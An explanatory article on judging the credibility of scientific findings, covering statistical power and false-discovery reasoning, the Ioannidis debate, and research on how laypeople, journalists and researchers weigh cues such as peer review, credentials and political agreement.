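# How to judge the credibility of a scientific result: peer review, researcher reputation, replication and specification search

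## What makes a scientific result credible?

The credibility of a scientific result is how much confidence its evidence warrants. In *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability*, the Center for Open Science (2025) bases that confidence on the study's methods, its control of bias, its precision, and the fit between its claims and its findings. The Center, a US nonprofit that has led several large projects to repeat published studies, adds that "credible" does not mean "true". Chance can lead a careful study to a wrong answer or a careless one to a right answer.

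Most readers learn about a result from a single paper or a news story about it. They cannot repeat the study, and few have the time or training to check the analysis. They rely instead on cues, which are features of the paper, its authors or its topic that help them judge whether the result is true. These include the journal's name, the authors' universities, the number of participants and how plausible the finding sounds. The journal's name matters because of peer review, in which an editor asks a few researchers in the same field whether the journal should publish a manuscript and what the authors should fix first. Many papers circulate before peer review as preprints, which the authors post online themselves.

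A paper usually contains several findings, some much better supported than others. It is therefore better to judge a single claim, such as "treatment A raised outcome B", than a whole paper.

### Effect size, p-value and power

In an invented study, researchers test whether walking improves memory. They randomly assign 80 office workers to walk for 20 minutes every day for a month, expecting some to give up, and 64 others to carry on as usual. Everyone then takes a 30-word memory test. The researchers exclude 16 walkers who skipped most of their walks and compare the remaining 64 with the other group. These 64 walkers recall 16.6 words on average, and the other group recalls 15.0.

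The effect size is how large the difference is. To compare it across studies, researchers often divide it by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. The result is called Cohen's d. If the standard deviation here is 4 words, d is 1.6 / 4 = 0.4. For an association between two measurements, such as hours of sleep and test scores, researchers usually report the correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1.

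The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if walking had no effect. Here it is about 0.025, which is below the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. As Wasserstein and Lazar explain in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (2016), the official position of the American Statistical Association, a p-value describes how the data fit a hypothesis, not the probability that the hypothesis is true. It is therefore a mistake to read 0.025 as a 2.5% chance that the claim is wrong, as many readers do. A p-value also doesn't measure importance, since a trivial effect will yield a tiny p-value in a large enough sample.

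Power is the chance that a study yields a significant result if an effect of a given size is real. With 64 people in each group, the walking study has 80% power if the true d is 0.5, but only about 35% if the true d is 0.28. Low power also makes significant results likely to be overestimates. With this sample, a difference is significant only if the observed d is about 0.35 or more, so if the true d is 0.28, every significant result is an overestimate. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, found some overestimation even at good power. In 100,000 simulated experiments with 78% power and a true difference of 1.0, the average difference among the significant results was 1.14.

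### Reproduction, robustness and replication

Researchers have used the terms for checking a result inconsistently, sometimes with opposite meanings. The Center for Open Science now distinguishes the terms by what the checker keeps from the original study and what they change.

In a reproduction, a second analyst runs the same analysis on the same walking data and checks whether it gives 16.6, 15.0 and 0.025 again. The attempt can fail because the data file is missing, the paper leaves out a step, or someone mistyped a number.

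A robustness check analyzes the same data in another way that a competent researcher could defend. The original team dropped the 16 walkers who skipped their walks. Another analyst might keep them, because people who give up on exercise may differ from people who persist, and dropping them spoils the random assignment. Suppose those 16 recalled 13 words on average. Including them would shrink the gap from 1.6 words to 0.9 and raise the p-value to about 0.2, so the original claim would depend on the decision to drop them.

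A replication tests the claim with independent data. A new team recruits new office workers and runs the trial again.

A result can pass one of these checks and fail another because each catches a different fault. The walking result could reproduce exactly and still disappear once an analyst puts the 16 excluded walkers back. It could also hold up under every reasonable analysis but fail to replicate if the first team happened to draw 64 walkers with good memories, since reanalyzing the same sample can't correct for that. If the team lost its data, nobody could reproduce the result, but walking may still help memory and a new trial may show it. A failed replication does not by itself refute a result, because a study with 80% power misses a real effect one time in five, and the new participants may differ from the old ones in some way that matters.

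*A Unified Framework to Quantify the Credibility of Scientific Findings* proposes grading findings on all of these checks and on the openness of their methods and data. Its premise is that a credible finding has "repeatedly survived risky falsification attempts". This standard is demanding, and readers usually encounter a claim before anyone has tried to falsify it.

### The share of significant results that are true

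For a claim that nobody has checked, the reader can still ask how often claims of that sort turn out to be true. Let π be the share of tested hypotheses in a field that are true, and α the false-positive rate, the chance that a test of a false hypothesis comes out significant anyway. Then

share of significant results that are true = (power × π) / (power × π + α × (1 − π))

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 200 are true (π = 0.2), with α at 0.05. At a power of 0.8, they detect 160 of the true ones. They also get significant results for 5% of the 800 false ones, or 40. So 160 of the 200 significant results are true, or 80%. At a power of 0.35, they detect only 70 true effects but still get 40 false positives, so the share that are true falls to 64%. The false-positive rate is 5% in both cases, but the lower power raises the share of significant results that are false from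 20% to 36%.

The reasoning comes from medical screening. Colquhoun's example is a test for mild cognitive impairment that detects 80% of people who have the condition and clears 95% of those who don't. If 1% of people have it, testing 10,000 people gives 80 true positives and 495 false ones, so 86% of the positives are false. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (Machete, 2026) traces the application to research to Browner and Newman, who argued in 1987 that to interpret a study's result, a scientist must estimate how probable the hypothesis was before the study.

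*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) made the formula famous. John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist, wrote it with the odds R = π / (1 − π), which makes it easy to see that a significant finding is more likely true than false when power × R is greater than α. He then added a term for bias, u, the proportion of analyses that should not have produced a finding but that researchers report as findings because of selective reporting, poor design or manipulation. Even a small u greatly raises the false-positive rate. At u = 0.10, the rate goes from 5% to 14.5%, because a tenth of the correctly negative results turn positive.

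With α at 0.05, the formula gives these shares of true results among the significant ones:

| π | Power 0.35 | Power 0.8 | Power 1 | Power 0.8, u = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 88% | 94% | 95% | 85% |
| 0.20 | 64% | 80% | 83% | 59% |
| 0.10 | 44% | 64% | 69% | 39% |
| 0.01 | 7% | 14% | 17% | 5% |

An unlimited sample would give perfect power, and *The Certainty Bound* (Pollanen, 2026) treats the share of significant results that are true at that power as a ceiling. If one tested hypothesis in ten is true and α is 0.05, that share cannot exceed 69% at any sample size. A stricter α raises it. With α at 0.005, one hypothesis in five true (π = 0.2) and power at 0.8, the share is 98%. However, Machete points out that a stricter threshold lowers power unless the researchers also collect more data.

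Ioannidis estimated the probability that a positive finding is true for several typical study designs. The probability was 85% for a large, well-run randomised trial of a treatment with an even chance of working. It was 20% for an exploratory study of disease risk factors, assuming one true relationship for every ten false ones and enough bias to turn 30% of would-be negative results into reported positives. For a search through thousands of genes, it was about 0.1%. Since he judged that most research resembles the weaker designs, he concluded that most published findings are false.

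### The dispute over Ioannidis's conclusion

Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Assessing the unreliability of the medical literature*, accepted Ioannidis's algebra but disputed his assumptions. They showed that his results depend mostly on his bias term, u. An exploratory claim that starts with a 9% chance of being true rises to 62% after a significant result if u is zero, but only to 20% if u is 0.30. The term also groups together practices that differ greatly in seriousness. For example, if a trial finds that a heart drug has no significant effect on deaths (p = 0.20) but a clear effect on heart function (p = 0.001), a team that plays up the second result misleads far less than one that falsifies the first, and readers who see both numbers can judge for themselves.

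They also objected that the formula treats all significant results alike. They calculated that, at 80% power, a p-value of exactly 0.05 multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 2.7, while one of exactly 0.001 multiplies them by 99. The formula multiplies the odds by 16 in both cases. In a shorter letter, *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis* (2007), they called the argument partly circular, because the only study designs whose claims ended up more than 50% likely to be true were those Ioannidis had given at least a 50% chance at the start.

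One of their corrections is that a single significant study does not become weaker evidence just because other teams are studying the same question. Ioannidis had argued that findings are less likely to be true in "hot" fields, where many teams do so. He calculated the probability that a claim is true when all one knows is that at least one of many studies was significant, and that probability does fall as the number of studies grows. The other teams' negative results make the claim less likely to be true, but a reader who sees only the positive study cannot take them into account.

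Ioannidis (2007), in a reply under his original title, called the two sides' methods "practically identical". He maintained that, even without bias, the share of positive findings that are true is probably below 50% for most research that is neither randomised nor large. Autzen (2022), in *Is the replication crisis a base-rate fallacy?*, used Ioannidis's starting probabilities without the bias term and got 94% for randomised trials, 84% for meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier studies) and 62% for exploratory epidemiology. These statements conflict less than they seem to, because Autzen's 62% assumes a power of 0.8, and the same exploratory study comes out at 29% with a power of 0.2. Whether "most" findings are false then depends on how many small exploratory studies a field publishes, which can't be calculated from a formula.

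Attempts to measure the share of discoveries that are false have not settled the question either. Jager and Leek (2014), in *An estimate of the science-wise false discovery rate*, applied a method from genomics to p-values in top medical journals. They estimated that 14% of the discoveries were false, according to Schimmack and Bartos (2021) in *Most published results in medical journals are not false*. Benjamini and Hechtlinger, two statisticians who commented on the work, thought 30% was more realistic. Science News, in *To make science better, watch out for statistical flaws*, suggested that further sources of error might raise the figure to 50%. *Sensitivity Analysis for False Discovery Rate Estimation with Published p-Values* (2026) reports an estimate of about 34 false discoveries among 70 in another set of results. These estimates differ partly because any method that uses only published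 p-values requires an assumption about which results get published.

The formula also simplifies by sorting hypotheses into true and false and giving every true effect the same power, whereas real effects vary in size. In *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, Neves, Tan and Amaral (2022) reran Ioannidis's scenarios with effects that varied continuously, counting an effect as true if its d was above 0.5. The probability that a positive finding was true changed little, staying between 17% and 20% for the exploratory study and between 76% and 85% for the good trial.

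A harder problem is that π cannot be observed in practice, as Machete objects. It also depends on which hypotheses one counts as similar. Autzen illustrates this with an imperfect HIV test. For a man in London, a positive result means a 2% chance of infection if one starts from the infection rate among all British men, but a 60% chance if one knows that he is gay or bisexual and starts from the rate in that group. Likewise, asking how often psychology findings are true gives a different answer from asking about small studies with surprising results. The formula is best used to see how the answer changes with the inputs, because its output for any one paper is only as good as the guess at π. *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology (2026)* points out that even when every researcher follows sound practice, the share of true findings can be low simply because exploratory work tests many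 unlikely hypotheses, so a false finding does not prove misconduct.

### The likelihood ratio of a cue

The same calculation is simpler in odds. A π of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying these odds by power / α, which is 16 at a power of 0.8, gives 4 to 1, or 80%. At a power of 0.35 the multiplier is 7, which gives odds of 7 to 4, or 64%. The multiplier is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often a piece of evidence turns up when a hypothesis is true than when it is false.

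The likelihood ratio of any cue is the share of true results that have it divided by the share of false results that have it. If 60% of true results and 30% of false ones come from samples above a certain size, the ratio is 2, and a sample that large raises the probability that a claim is true from 80% to 89%. If 90% of both true and false results come with professional-looking figures, the ratio is 1, and the figures leave the probability at 80%. A cue with a ratio below 1 makes the claim less likely to be true.

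Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) argue in *Phantom Evidence* that a result's credibility depends mostly on how often unsound work looks convincing, because nearly all sound work does. An editor who remembers that the best papers were all beautifully written still needs to know how many of the bad ones were too. Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend running the whole procedure on cases where the effect is absent and counting how often a convincing result still appears. They also show that once researchers have recorded the data, better prose or sharper images add no information about whether the claim is true.

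A second study can add a lot of evidence because likelihood ratios multiply when the pieces of evidence are independent. Two independent significant results at a power of 0.8 multiply the odds by 16 × 16 = 256 and raise the probability that a claim is true from 20% to 98%. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, worked out a less favourable case, with one true relationship for every ten false ones and a power of only 0.2. In that case, if at least three of ten studies are significant, the claim has a 74% chance of being true. They assumed identical studies and no selective reporting, and either assumption can fail. Likelihood ratios don't multiply when cues share a source, so ten news stories written from one press release provide about as much evidence as the press release itself.

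A ratio can also change with time. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied preprints from three large repositories, using word patterns in the abstracts to identify those written with the help of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. More complex writing was associated with a better chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue among papers without signs of such help, but with a worse chance among papers that had them. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference. The detection method makes mistakes, and approval by reviewers doesn't establish that a result is true. The likely reason for the reversal is that complex, polished prose used to take effort and a command of the subject, whereas a language model can produce it with almost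 no effort from the writer.

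## How do laypeople, journalists and researchers decide which results to believe?

Researchers study which cues people rely on mainly in two ways. They ask people in surveys or interviews, or they run experiments that change one cue, keep everything else the same, and measure how much people's ratings change. The two methods can give different answers, because people don't always know what sways them and may prefer to give respectable reasons. Neither method shows whether a cue deserves its influence, which depends on how much more often it accompanies true results than false ones.

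### The labels "peer-reviewed" and "preprint"

The word "preprint" alone barely changes how laypeople judge a finding. *Caution, Preprint!* (Wingen, Berkessel and Dohle, 2022) reports five experiments on this in Germany and the United States. In four of them, participants read short descriptions of five findings from psychology and behavioural economics, such as "Poverty drains people's attention", and rated how credible each was from 1 to 7. Some participants learned that the findings came from peer-reviewed journals, and others that they came from preprints. In the other experiment, the third, participants rated preprints and peer-reviewed articles in general.

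| Experiment | Information about preprints | Peer-reviewed | Preprint | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (204 people, Germany) | Label only | 4.24 | 4.09 | 0.15 |
| 2 (466 people, US) | Label only | 4.73 | 4.58 | 0.15 |
| 3 (52 people, Germany) | Full explanation, both types rated side by side | 5.63 | 4.00 | 1.63 |
| 4 (113 people, Germany) | Full explanation | 4.15 | 3.67 | 0.48 |
| 5 (727 people, US) | "Not peer reviewed", no explanation | 4.65 | 4.42 | 0.23 |
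| 5 | Short explanation from the preprint's authors | 4.65 | 4.39 | 0.26 |
| 5 | Short explanation from another source | 4.65 | 4.31 | 0.34 |

When participants saw only a label, those in both countries rated preprints 0.15 points lower than peer-reviewed articles, and neither difference was statistically significant. Wingen and colleagues conclude that laypeople find the two equally credible. Their tests rule out a large difference, but a small one is still possible, since both gaps were the same size and in the same direction.

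Participants given the full explanation read that peer review is the "gold standard" of scientific journals and that preprints had not been through it. The gap for specific findings then grew to 0.48 points (d = 0.70). The 1.63-point gap in the third experiment is less informative because participants had just read the explanation and rated both kinds of article side by side, so they could easily guess what the researchers expected. In the large American sample, the gap was only 0.23 to 0.34 points (d between 0.21 and 0.33). The three preprint groups in that sample did not differ significantly, so a brief note that the findings had not been peer-reviewed had about the same effect as an explanation.

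The German participants may have reacted more strongly because most of them were students, who probably know more about academic publishing. In the American sample, too, the explanation had more effect on people who said they knew the publication process well. The explanation seems to have lowered trust in preprints rather than raised trust in journals. The average for preprints fell from 4.09 in the first experiment to 3.67 in the fourth, while the average for journal articles hardly changed, although the two experiments used different people.

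Ordinary readers will probably react less than these participants did. In the two American experiments, Wingen and colleagues excluded everyone who twice failed a comprehension check, about a third of those recruited. They reported a further experiment, which had found no effect, only in the supplement because many of its respondents seemed inattentive. Readers also get little help from preprints themselves. Of 200 recent ones on two servers, 27.5% were labelled as preprints and 15.5% as not yet peer reviewed, and none included an explanation that peer review serves as a quality check.

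All five findings had in fact appeared in *Nature* or *Science*, so all had passed peer review. A project published in 2018 repeated 21 social-science experiments from those journals. It failed to replicate two of the five findings, that analytical thinking promotes religious disbelief and that poverty drains attention, but replicated the other three. Wingen and colleagues averaged each participant's ratings over all five findings, so their results do not show whether participants had more confidence in the three that replicated.

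People reading science news judge the reporter as well as the research. In *Using Preprint Sources in Science News*, Ratcliff, Fleerackers and colleagues (2025) gave American adults a news report that described COVID-19 research either as a "preprint", with varying amounts of detail, or as a "study". Overall, the wording made no difference to the credibility of the report or the scientists. Among people who noticed the disclosure, it raised the credibility of both. Among Republicans, it lowered credibility to the extent that it made the science seem uncertain. These last two results are weaker evidence, because the researchers could assign people to a version of the story but not to noticing what it said. They suggest that admitting a study is unreviewed can make a journalist look more honest without making the result look more likely to be true.

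### What laypeople look for in a scientist

Laypeople give scientists a good deal of credit even when the message makes no sense. In *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022) showed 10,195 people in 24 countries obscure, meaningless statements randomly attributed to a scientist or a spiritual guru. People rated the scientist's statement 0.70 points more credible on a 7-point scale, and they rated it higher than the guru's in every country.

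The team had expected religious people to favour the guru and non-religious people to favour the scientist, with no overall preference. More religious people did have a weaker preference for the scientist, but it fell by only 0.21 points for each standard deviation of religiosity. At that rate, a person would have to be more than three standard deviations more religious than average to have no preference for the scientist. However, the guru belonged to no particular religion, and participants might have responded more favourably to a leader of their own faith.

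In an American study, people also rated ordinary scientific claims as modestly more accurate when they were attributed to specific experts, especially if the people were conservatives (Dolan, 2025, *Liberals trust experts more than conservatives, but expert labels still matter*). *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* reports three experiments in which Australian and online participants read a scientist's claim followed by someone who disagreed with it. They trusted the scientist more, and found the claim more believable, when the critic had no expertise in the subject.

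Choosing between two groups of scientists is harder because both have expertise. Johnson (2022), in *An Audience-Centered Analysis of Cues to Which Group of Disputing Scientists*, had 534 Americans each read about a dispute over dark matter, dietary salt or nanotechnology, then evaluate 22 cues for deciding which side was right. They rated the scientists' experience and an advanced degree in a related field among the best cues, along with signs of good research such as control groups and independent replication. They rated whether the scientists could profit from their position, whether the participant would benefit from it, and whether the scientists were American among the worst.

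Financial interests ranked surprisingly low, given that people in Johnson's earlier focus groups had stressed them. Johnson suggests that the survey respondents may have assumed both sides had something to gain. A motive that both sides share can't help anyone choose between them. Respondents who did better on a test of scientific reasoning had less faith in degrees and experience as cues. They also tended to have more faith in replication, but that difference was not statistically significant.

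These are all reports of what people think they use. For eight of the cues, Johnson could compare the survey ranking with experiments that had measured how often each cue changed which side people chose. The rank correlation was 0.71, which suggests that people have fair insight into what persuades them, although eight cues are too few for a precise estimate. People seem to underrate how much the share of scientists on each side influences them. Survey respondents rated it among neither the best nor the worst cues, but it has been one of the most influential in experiments.

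In *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise*, Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker (2026) also compared what people say with what they do. They first asked 208 Americans how relevant 18 attributes were for deciding whether someone is an expert on nutrition, skincare, stock investments, abortion, homelessness or police brutality. Participants rated personal experience, intelligence, moral character, financial incentives and reputation among the public highest, ahead of years of education, a relevant degree and awards from peers.

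The team then showed 498 other people short biographies of invented experts on the same topics. In this conjoint experiment, the experts' attributes varied independently, so that the effect of each could be measured separately. People trusted an expert more if the expert had researched the topic for a long time (by 0.54 standard deviations), had a relevant degree (0.53) or had recognition from other scientists (0.41). Personal experience of the topic added only 0.16, a degree from an Ivy League university 0.11 and a large public following 0.09.

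Güngör and colleagues see considerable overlap between the two sets of answers. The answers do overlap on degrees and recognition from peers, but personal experience and public reputation counted for much less in the biographies than in the survey. The survey asked about one attribute at a time, which makes it easy to call each one relevant because respondents don't have to weigh it against the others.

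The same cue can also matter on one topic and not on another. Wealth affected trust only for advice on stocks, where being a self-made multimillionaire raised trust as much as having a degree in finance rather than classics. One good attribute also made people think better of the others. For example, participants thought that experts with a relevant degree had studied the topic for longer and attended a more prestigious university, regardless of what the biography said about either.

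These studies concern people who give advice, and the results may not carry over to researchers who publish papers. If they do, papers usually omit the information about their authors that laypeople find most persuasive. A paper normally names the authors' universities but not how long they have worked on the topic.

Laypeople also have views on how researchers should handle data, though they can rarely check what researchers did. Godoy Bottesini (2022), in *Research Practices in Psychology and How We Communicate About Them*, surveyed 1,873 people who had just taken part in psychology studies. Between 68% and 81% called practices such as reporting only the most favourable results unacceptable, and between 71% and 80% supported open research practices such as sharing data. But 19% expressed a positive or neutral view of fraud, which led her to question how carefully some of them had answered.

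### Journalists

Science journalists routinely have to judge which results to believe, and most laypeople hear about a result only if a journalist has found it worth reporting. In *How Do Science Journalists Evaluate Psychology Research?* (2023), Bottesini, Aschwanden and colleagues gave 181 journalists descriptions of made-up psychology studies and asked how trustworthy and newsworthy each finding was. The researchers varied the number of participants, how well the participants represented the wider population, the p-value, and the prestige of the researcher's university.

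Only sample size had a clear effect. Larger samples raised both ratings by about two-thirds of a point on a 7-point scale. University prestige had no effect. The results for the p-value and the sample's representativeness were inconclusive, although any effect was probably small. In an earlier version of the study, a dissertation chapter, Godoy Bottesini was more confident and ruled out any effect of practical importance for prestige, the p-value and representativeness.

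The weak response to p-values matters because the researchers chose the values to be informative. Godoy Bottesini's dissertation explains that a well-designed study of a real effect should usually give a p-value far below 0.05. Values just under the threshold are more common when researchers have tried several analyses and reported the one that gave a significant result. A journalist who treats 0.04 and 0.001 alike therefore misses a warning sign, though an imperfect one.

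In interviews, journalists talk much more about prestige. For *From impact metrics and open science to communicating research* (2025), Fleerackers, Moorhead and colleagues interviewed 19 health and science journalists who wrote for outlets such as *The Guardian*, *Wired* and *Popular Science*. Some described peer review as a guarantee of quality and used a journal's reputation or citation figures to decide what to cover. One, who works for a science blog, named *Nature*, *Science* and *PLOS ONE* as "journals that you almost don't have to question too much". Others were well aware of failed replications and the pressure on researchers to publish. They read the methods, asked whether a study could show causation or only correlation, and preferred large samples and randomised trials. A few had run their own statistical tests on public data.

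The University of Amsterdam's *The hidden cost of reputation driven science reporting* (2025) reports that the journal's reputation was "by far" the benchmark that interviewed journalists used most. Some avoided all unfamiliar journals. Several considered open-access journals, which anyone can read for free, less reliable, and some took spelling mistakes as a sign of poor research. EASE's *I'd Like to Think I'd Be Able to Spot One* (2025), from an association of science editors, objects that such habits nearly exclude open-access journals and research from developing countries, but adds that the same journalists closely examined the methods of individual articles and consulted independent experts.

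The interviews and the experiment conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different cues. The experiment varied the prestige of the university, while the journalists in the interviews talked mostly about the journal. A journal's editors have at least chosen to publish the paper, whereas a university's reputation rests on the work of thousands of other people. Exploratory analyses by Bottesini and colleagues also suggested that journal prestige might matter more, along with whether the study was an experiment. The experiment also gave journalists a short summary that clearly showed the sample size. A journalist on deadline with a 40-page paper may look at the journal's name first and never reach the methods.

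Journalists also seem more interested in covering more credible studies. In *Can Results-Blind Selection Improve Science Communication?*, 413 practising journalists, editors, journalism teachers and graduate students read summaries of real social-psychology studies and rated how interested they were in reporting on them. They preferred studies that had replicated to those that had not. They also preferred studies with a preregistration, a dated public record of the hypotheses and planned analysis made before the researchers see the data. Both preferences appeared even when the summary left out the results. However, the ratings measured interest in covering a study, which is not the same as believing it.

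### Researchers

Researchers can judge methods better than most other readers. But on a hiring or grant committee, they must assess many people's work quickly, often outside their own specialty. *A survey of how biology researchers assess credibility* (Hrynaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) covered 485 biologists who had served on such committees in the previous two years. Ninety percent said it was very or extremely important to evaluate whether a candidate's research was credible, but fewer than half were satisfied with their ability to do so.

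Of these biologists, 57% normally judged credibility by at least one of three indirect signs: the journal's reputation, the lab's reputation, or the journal impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles. Times Higher Education's *Journal impact factors still exert 'undue influence'* reports that journal reputation was the most common of the three, at 48%. Only 1–2% relied on such signs alone, so almost everyone who used them also looked at something in the research itself. The survey did not measure how much each sign influenced their judgment.

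The sample was far from random. PLOS, a publisher of open-access journals, sent invitations to almost 177,000 addresses of people who had published with it, and 77% of the responses came from its email lists. People who care about how committees assess research were probably more likely to reply.

The biologists' dissatisfaction helps to explain why they use the journal to judge credibility. Their perceived ability fell furthest short of a task's importance when they had to detect fabrication and plagiarism or judge whether the methods were suitable and complete. Both tasks take a lot of time, and publication in a respected journal seems to offer assurance that someone else has already done them. In the earlier interviews with cell biologists behind *Researchers Goals When Assessing Credibility and Impact* (2022), researchers also relied on journal-based signs. Hrynaszkiewicz and colleagues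 add that some of these researchers used a journal's reputation to infer how careful its peer review was.

People who say they value credibility may not all mean the same thing by it. The biologists who thought it important to assess whether research was "credible" also tended to think it important to assess whether it was trustworthy (a correlation of 0.57) and well designed (0.41). The correlation was weaker (0.26) with thinking it important to assess whether the authors had shared their materials openly.

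Openness mattered more to researchers in a survey about preprints, which don't carry a journal's name. Soderberg, Errington and Nosek (2020) asked 3,759 researchers what they would want to know when judging a preprint's credibility. Respondents rated open data and materials and independent checks of the authors' claims as more important than information about the authors. The two surveys' results may differ partly because the questions did. Someone reading a preprint can't rely on a familiar journal title, as a committee member can, and has to look for something else.

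Surveys like these probably make researchers look more rigorous than they are. Elsevier, an academic publisher, reports in *Why researchers are placing greater trust in transparent research* (2026) that 78% of researchers call a study's design very or extremely important in deciding whether to trust it. Scientists would find it awkward to say that design matters little to them. Only an experiment can show whether design affects their trust more than a famous name does.

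Field and colleagues (2020) asked 209 academics how far they trusted a study's results, varying whether the study was preregistered and whether the participant was familiar with its author. The results were too ambiguous to show whether either factor affected trust. Many participants had not taken in the information that was varied, and the team had to exclude 68% of the complete responses. The experiment also illustrates a practical limit on such cues, which can't influence readers who overlook them.

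### Results that agree with what people already believe

Readers, including scientists, also judge a result by whether it fits what they already believe. In a 1993 study, Jonathan Koehler gave research reports to science students and, separately, to practising scientists on both sides of the argument over extrasensory perception. Both the students and the scientists thought a report was better when its results agreed with their beliefs. The bias was stronger for broad judgments, such as the overall quality of the methods, than for specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate.

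It is reasonable for readers to let their prior beliefs influence them somewhat, because a claim that was unlikely to begin with is still less probable after a significant result than a plausible claim with the same result. Two readers can therefore agree that a study of extrasensory perception was well done and still disagree about whether to believe its result.

Giving the study itself a lower mark is harder to justify, since the methods are the same whatever the result. Koehler allowed that even this might be rational, because an implausible result makes it more likely that something went wrong that the report doesn't mention. But a reader who judges studies this way may find flaws mainly in unwelcome ones, and then count those flaws as fresh evidence for the original belief.

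One remedy for favouring findings that fit one's own beliefs is to judge a study before seeing its results. In *Can Results-Blind Selection Improve Science Communication?*, the research summaries varied in whether the finding fitted participants' beliefs, and hiding the results showed some potential to reduce the preference for agreeable findings. Readers can try this by reading a paper's methods section before its abstract, although the title often gives the result away.

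### When cues conflict

The best evidence on conflicting cues comes from the third experiment by Güngör and colleagues, which tested a researcher's qualifications against agreement with the participant's views. They showed 1,776 people a short biography of a fictional researcher who had written a best-selling book on abortion. The researcher had either a degree in medicine and a long record of research on the topic, or a degree in mechanical engineering, ten years at a consulting company and only three years of work on abortion before the book. Some biographies described the researcher as pro-choice, some as pro-life, and some didn't mention an opinion.

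When participants did not know the researcher's views, they rated their trust in the qualified one at 4.92 on a 7-point scale and in the less qualified one at 3.98. A qualified researcher who disagreed with the participant scored 4.01, about the same as a less qualified researcher whose views were unknown. A less qualified researcher who agreed scored 5.05. Overall, the researcher's views affected trust more than twice as much as qualifications did. Pro-choice and pro-life participants were about equally biased, and the bias was stronger among people with firmer moral convictions about abortion.

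Participants trusted the qualified researcher more, whether or not they shared that person's views. But they also thought that a researcher who agreed with them had a more relevant academic background and had spent longer studying the topic, even though the biography stated both facts. This is hard to defend as a sensible use of prior belief, because a participant's opinion on abortion does not affect how relevant an engineering degree is to it.

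A survey would have missed this, because participants in the first study by Güngör and colleagues did not rate an expert's politics as highly relevant. They either did not know how much it would affect them or did not want to admit it. The team chose abortion because most people already have an opinion on it. On less divisive subjects, an expert's qualifications may well matter more than their politics.

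Politics can also distort people's judgments of competence where it is irrelevant. Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, found that people believed others who shared their politics were better at an unrelated task. They turned to these people for help even when someone else had a more accurate track record, which is a much more direct sign of competence than a degree.

On nonpolitical topics, cues closely related to the research tend to affect trust more than prestige does. In one experiment, a relevant degree raised laypeople's trust about five times as much as an Ivy League degree did. In another, journalists responded to the sample size but not to the university. Neither experiment varied the journal, the form of prestige that journalists and researchers mention most, so the results don't show that prestige in general has little influence.

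None of the experiments described here tested how people judge a study whose quality doesn't match its journal's reputation. Readers face that conflict whenever a famous journal publishes a small study or a careful team posts a large one as a preprint. They face similar conflicts when a peer-reviewed result later fails to replicate, or when a well-known author's new paper has weak statistics. An ongoing experiment, *When "Peer-reviewed" Isn't*, comes closest. It changes only the journal label and keeps the research the same. So far the label has affected how credible people find the work, but this design can't show whether a better study would make people overlook a worse journal.

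## What does peer review tell a reader about a result?

The label "peer-reviewed" should raise a reader's confidence in a result only to the extent that true claims pass review more often than false ones. Nobody can measure that difference directly, because it would require knowing which of the submitted claims are true. Researchers have instead tested parts of the process, for example by planting errors in a manuscript and counting how many the reviewers find.

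### From submission to publication

Authors normally submit a manuscript to one journal at a time. An editor reads it and may reject it before review because it doesn't suit the journal or looks too weak or unimportant. Otherwise the editor invites reviewers, usually two or three, who work unpaid and often anonymously. Each writes a report and recommends acceptance, revision or rejection. The editor then decides, and isn't bound by the recommendations. If the editor asks for revisions, the authors change the paper, answer the comments one by one and send it back, sometimes more than once. An evaluation usually takes several months, according to *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel, Barwich and colleagues, 2025), and a paper that several journals reject in turn may take years.

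Most peer review reports are short. Malički and Mehmani (2024), in *Structured peer review*, cite an average of 368 words across 6.8 million reviews. They also checked 105 conventional reports on manuscripts sent to 23 journals for nine topics that editors care about, such as whether the data support the conclusions. The typical report covered four of them, and 29% did not address the statistics.

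Reviewers judge what the authors chose to write down. They seldom rerun the analysis, and often they couldn't, because the authors have not shared the data. They may not check the paper itself closely either. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the review form that a large machine-learning conference used in 2021. The form had five levels of confidence, and a reviewer who chose the middle one, "fairly confident", was also declaring that they had not carefully checked the mathematics and other details.

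Even a careful reviewer can't tell from a manuscript that the researchers tried an analysis and left it out. In the invented walking study, a reviewer who reads that the team excluded 16 walkers can object. But if the team also tested attention and mood, found nothing, and wrote up only the memory test, the manuscript would look exactly like one from a team that had planned only that test.

### Planted errors

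Godlee and colleagues (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, took a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of them. According to *The Peer Review Process*, a 2024 overview, nobody found more than five. The trial tested whether hiding the authors' names from reviewers, or making reviewers sign their reports, would help them find more errors, and neither did.

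*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports similar results from a larger trial at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. The researchers randomly assigned 607 reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught course or no training, and sent them all the same three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and training made little difference.

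Reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did, so the missed errors can't all be explained by reviewers finding one fatal flaw and seeing no reason to list the rest. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, which can make a trial's two groups differ from the start. Over 60% of those who recommended rejection noticed it, compared with less than 40% of those who didn't.

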